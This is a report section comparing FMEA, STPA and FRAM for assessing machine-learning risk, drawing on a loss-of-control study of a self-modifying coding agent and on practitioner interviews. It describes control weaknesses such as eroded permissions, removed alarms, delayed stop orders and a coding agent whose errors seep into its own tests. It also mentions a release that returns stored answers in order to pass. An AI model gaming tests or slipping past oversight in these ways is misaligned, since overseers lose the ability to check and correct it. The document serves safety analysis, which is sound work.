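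In a broader study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a typical AI company that lets a coding agent change its own software. They used STPA with two related methods instead of FMEA because they were looking for risks that arise between components.

They used the first to search published safety policies for gaps in responsibility. The policies named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could restrict or pause it and nobody who had to report incidents. The companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so. The STPA itself showed that an order to stop the agent could come too late if the warning was delayed or approval was slow.

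The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for systems in which every step works acceptably. The analyst asks what happens when several steps vary in the same direction. In one pattern from Carlucci and colleagues, exceptions to the agent's permissions build up, staff remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and the number of code changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision is reasonable, but the combined effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that four independent checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes, so that all four miss one in 10,000. If each check's miss rate rises to 30 per cent, all four miss 81 in 10,000.

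When developers judge a coding agent by its tests, the agent's mistakes can spread into the tests that should catch them, even if it never tries to cheat. This can happen because the code, tests and documentation it adds become the standard for judging later changes.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they can't say whether any of this has happened. They also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, so STPA shares FMEA's repeatability problem. FRAM is also weak on metric-driven failures because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, whereas training can push a model towards whatever a control fails to detect.

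### Obstacles inside companies

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. In each interview, held between June and August 2022, the researchers explained each method in about five minutes, using an example such as a car tyre, and then discussed it for ten.

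Most participants liked the structure of both methods. FMEA seemed closer to what they already did, but they worried that it gave them no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, but thought it would require more training and more cooperation between teams. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA requires.

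They also described obstacles that would affect either method:

- Product teams earn rewards for launches, and a risk assessment can delay one.
- Reviews are sometimes optional, so teams can avoid them.
- Nobody is clearly responsible for some parts of a system, such as a dataset that several products use.
- The people who find a problem may have no authority to fix it.
- The team may not include anyone who understands the communities at risk.
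- For a new technology, nobody can say whether a harm is 10 or 90 per cent likely.

The participants mostly worked for large companies in North America and had never used FMEA or STPA in earnest, so their opinions of the methods were first impressions. What they said about the obstacles is better evidence, because they knew the obstacles from their daily work.

Participants also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Khlaaf proposes assessing each use separately and describing the conditions under which the system should operate. For example, a self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city. Assessing uses separately makes the analysis manageable, but a company whose chat assistant can discuss anything would still have to decide which of its many uses to assess.

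### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on where the harm could arise.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One team controls a known sequence of steps, such as cleaning data | FMEA |
| The design is still easy to change, or safety depends on several teams | STPA |
| One metric influences training, launches and bonuses | Both |

FMEA suits people who know one process in detail, while STPA needs someone with an overview of the whole system. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA earlier, because changing how the parts of a system work together is usually harder than changing one part.

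For a metric-driven failure, a team could combine STPA with the extended FMEA, although no published standard sets out this combination. The team would start with STPA's list of losses, which is less likely than a statement of the product's function to leave out harm from success. It would then draw the control structure and mark who receives which metric. Next, it would list the behaviours that raise each metric, a step that the extended FMEA has and STPA lacks. Each behaviour supplies a context for an unsafe control action. For the coding agent, one such action would be "The team releases a version that returns stored answers." If no feedback about a harm reaches anyone who could act on it, the team should give that row a detection score of 10.

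A small team without time for both analyses could keep its FMEA worksheet and add a single diagram of who receives which numbers. The diagram would take perhaps an afternoon and would reveal the recommender's missing feedback.

### What both methods miss

Neither method can reveal a behaviour that nobody on the team can imagine. The prompts help people search, but someone still has to think of stored answers or hidden flattery. One practitioner in the interviews called these risks "unknown unknowns". A company can partly make up for this by collecting feedback that doesn't depend on predicting the behaviour, for instance by having someone read a random sample of complaints each week.

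Competition between companies is another gap. An analyst can record it as a reason managers ignore a warning, as Mylius did, but the analysis of one company includes nobody who can restrain its rivals. Suppose two video services each earn 10 if both limit regretted videos and 8 if neither does. If only one does, it earns 5 and its rival earns 12. Each service earns more by not limiting them, whatever the other does, so both end up with 8. Completing a flawless worksheet wouldn't change either service's incentive. An analyst could widen the scope to include a regulator, but the team that commissioned the analysis can't give the regulator orders.

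The methods also don't settle whether a product should exist. In their report on the interviews, Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer, but wouldn't resolve the objection that this judgement shouldn't be automated at all.

Finally, some organisations don't want to know what the analysis would find. Managers can choose a scope that leaves out their own targets, staff the team with people who seldom object, or launch without acting on the results. Rismani and colleagues warn in the PHASE paper that a poor analysis can itself do harm, because a company can use it to justify unsafe choices and reassure outsiders. An outside reviewer can ask for two things that are hard to fake: an example of a launch that was delayed or changed because of an earlier analysis, and the name of the person who had the authority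 to make that decision.
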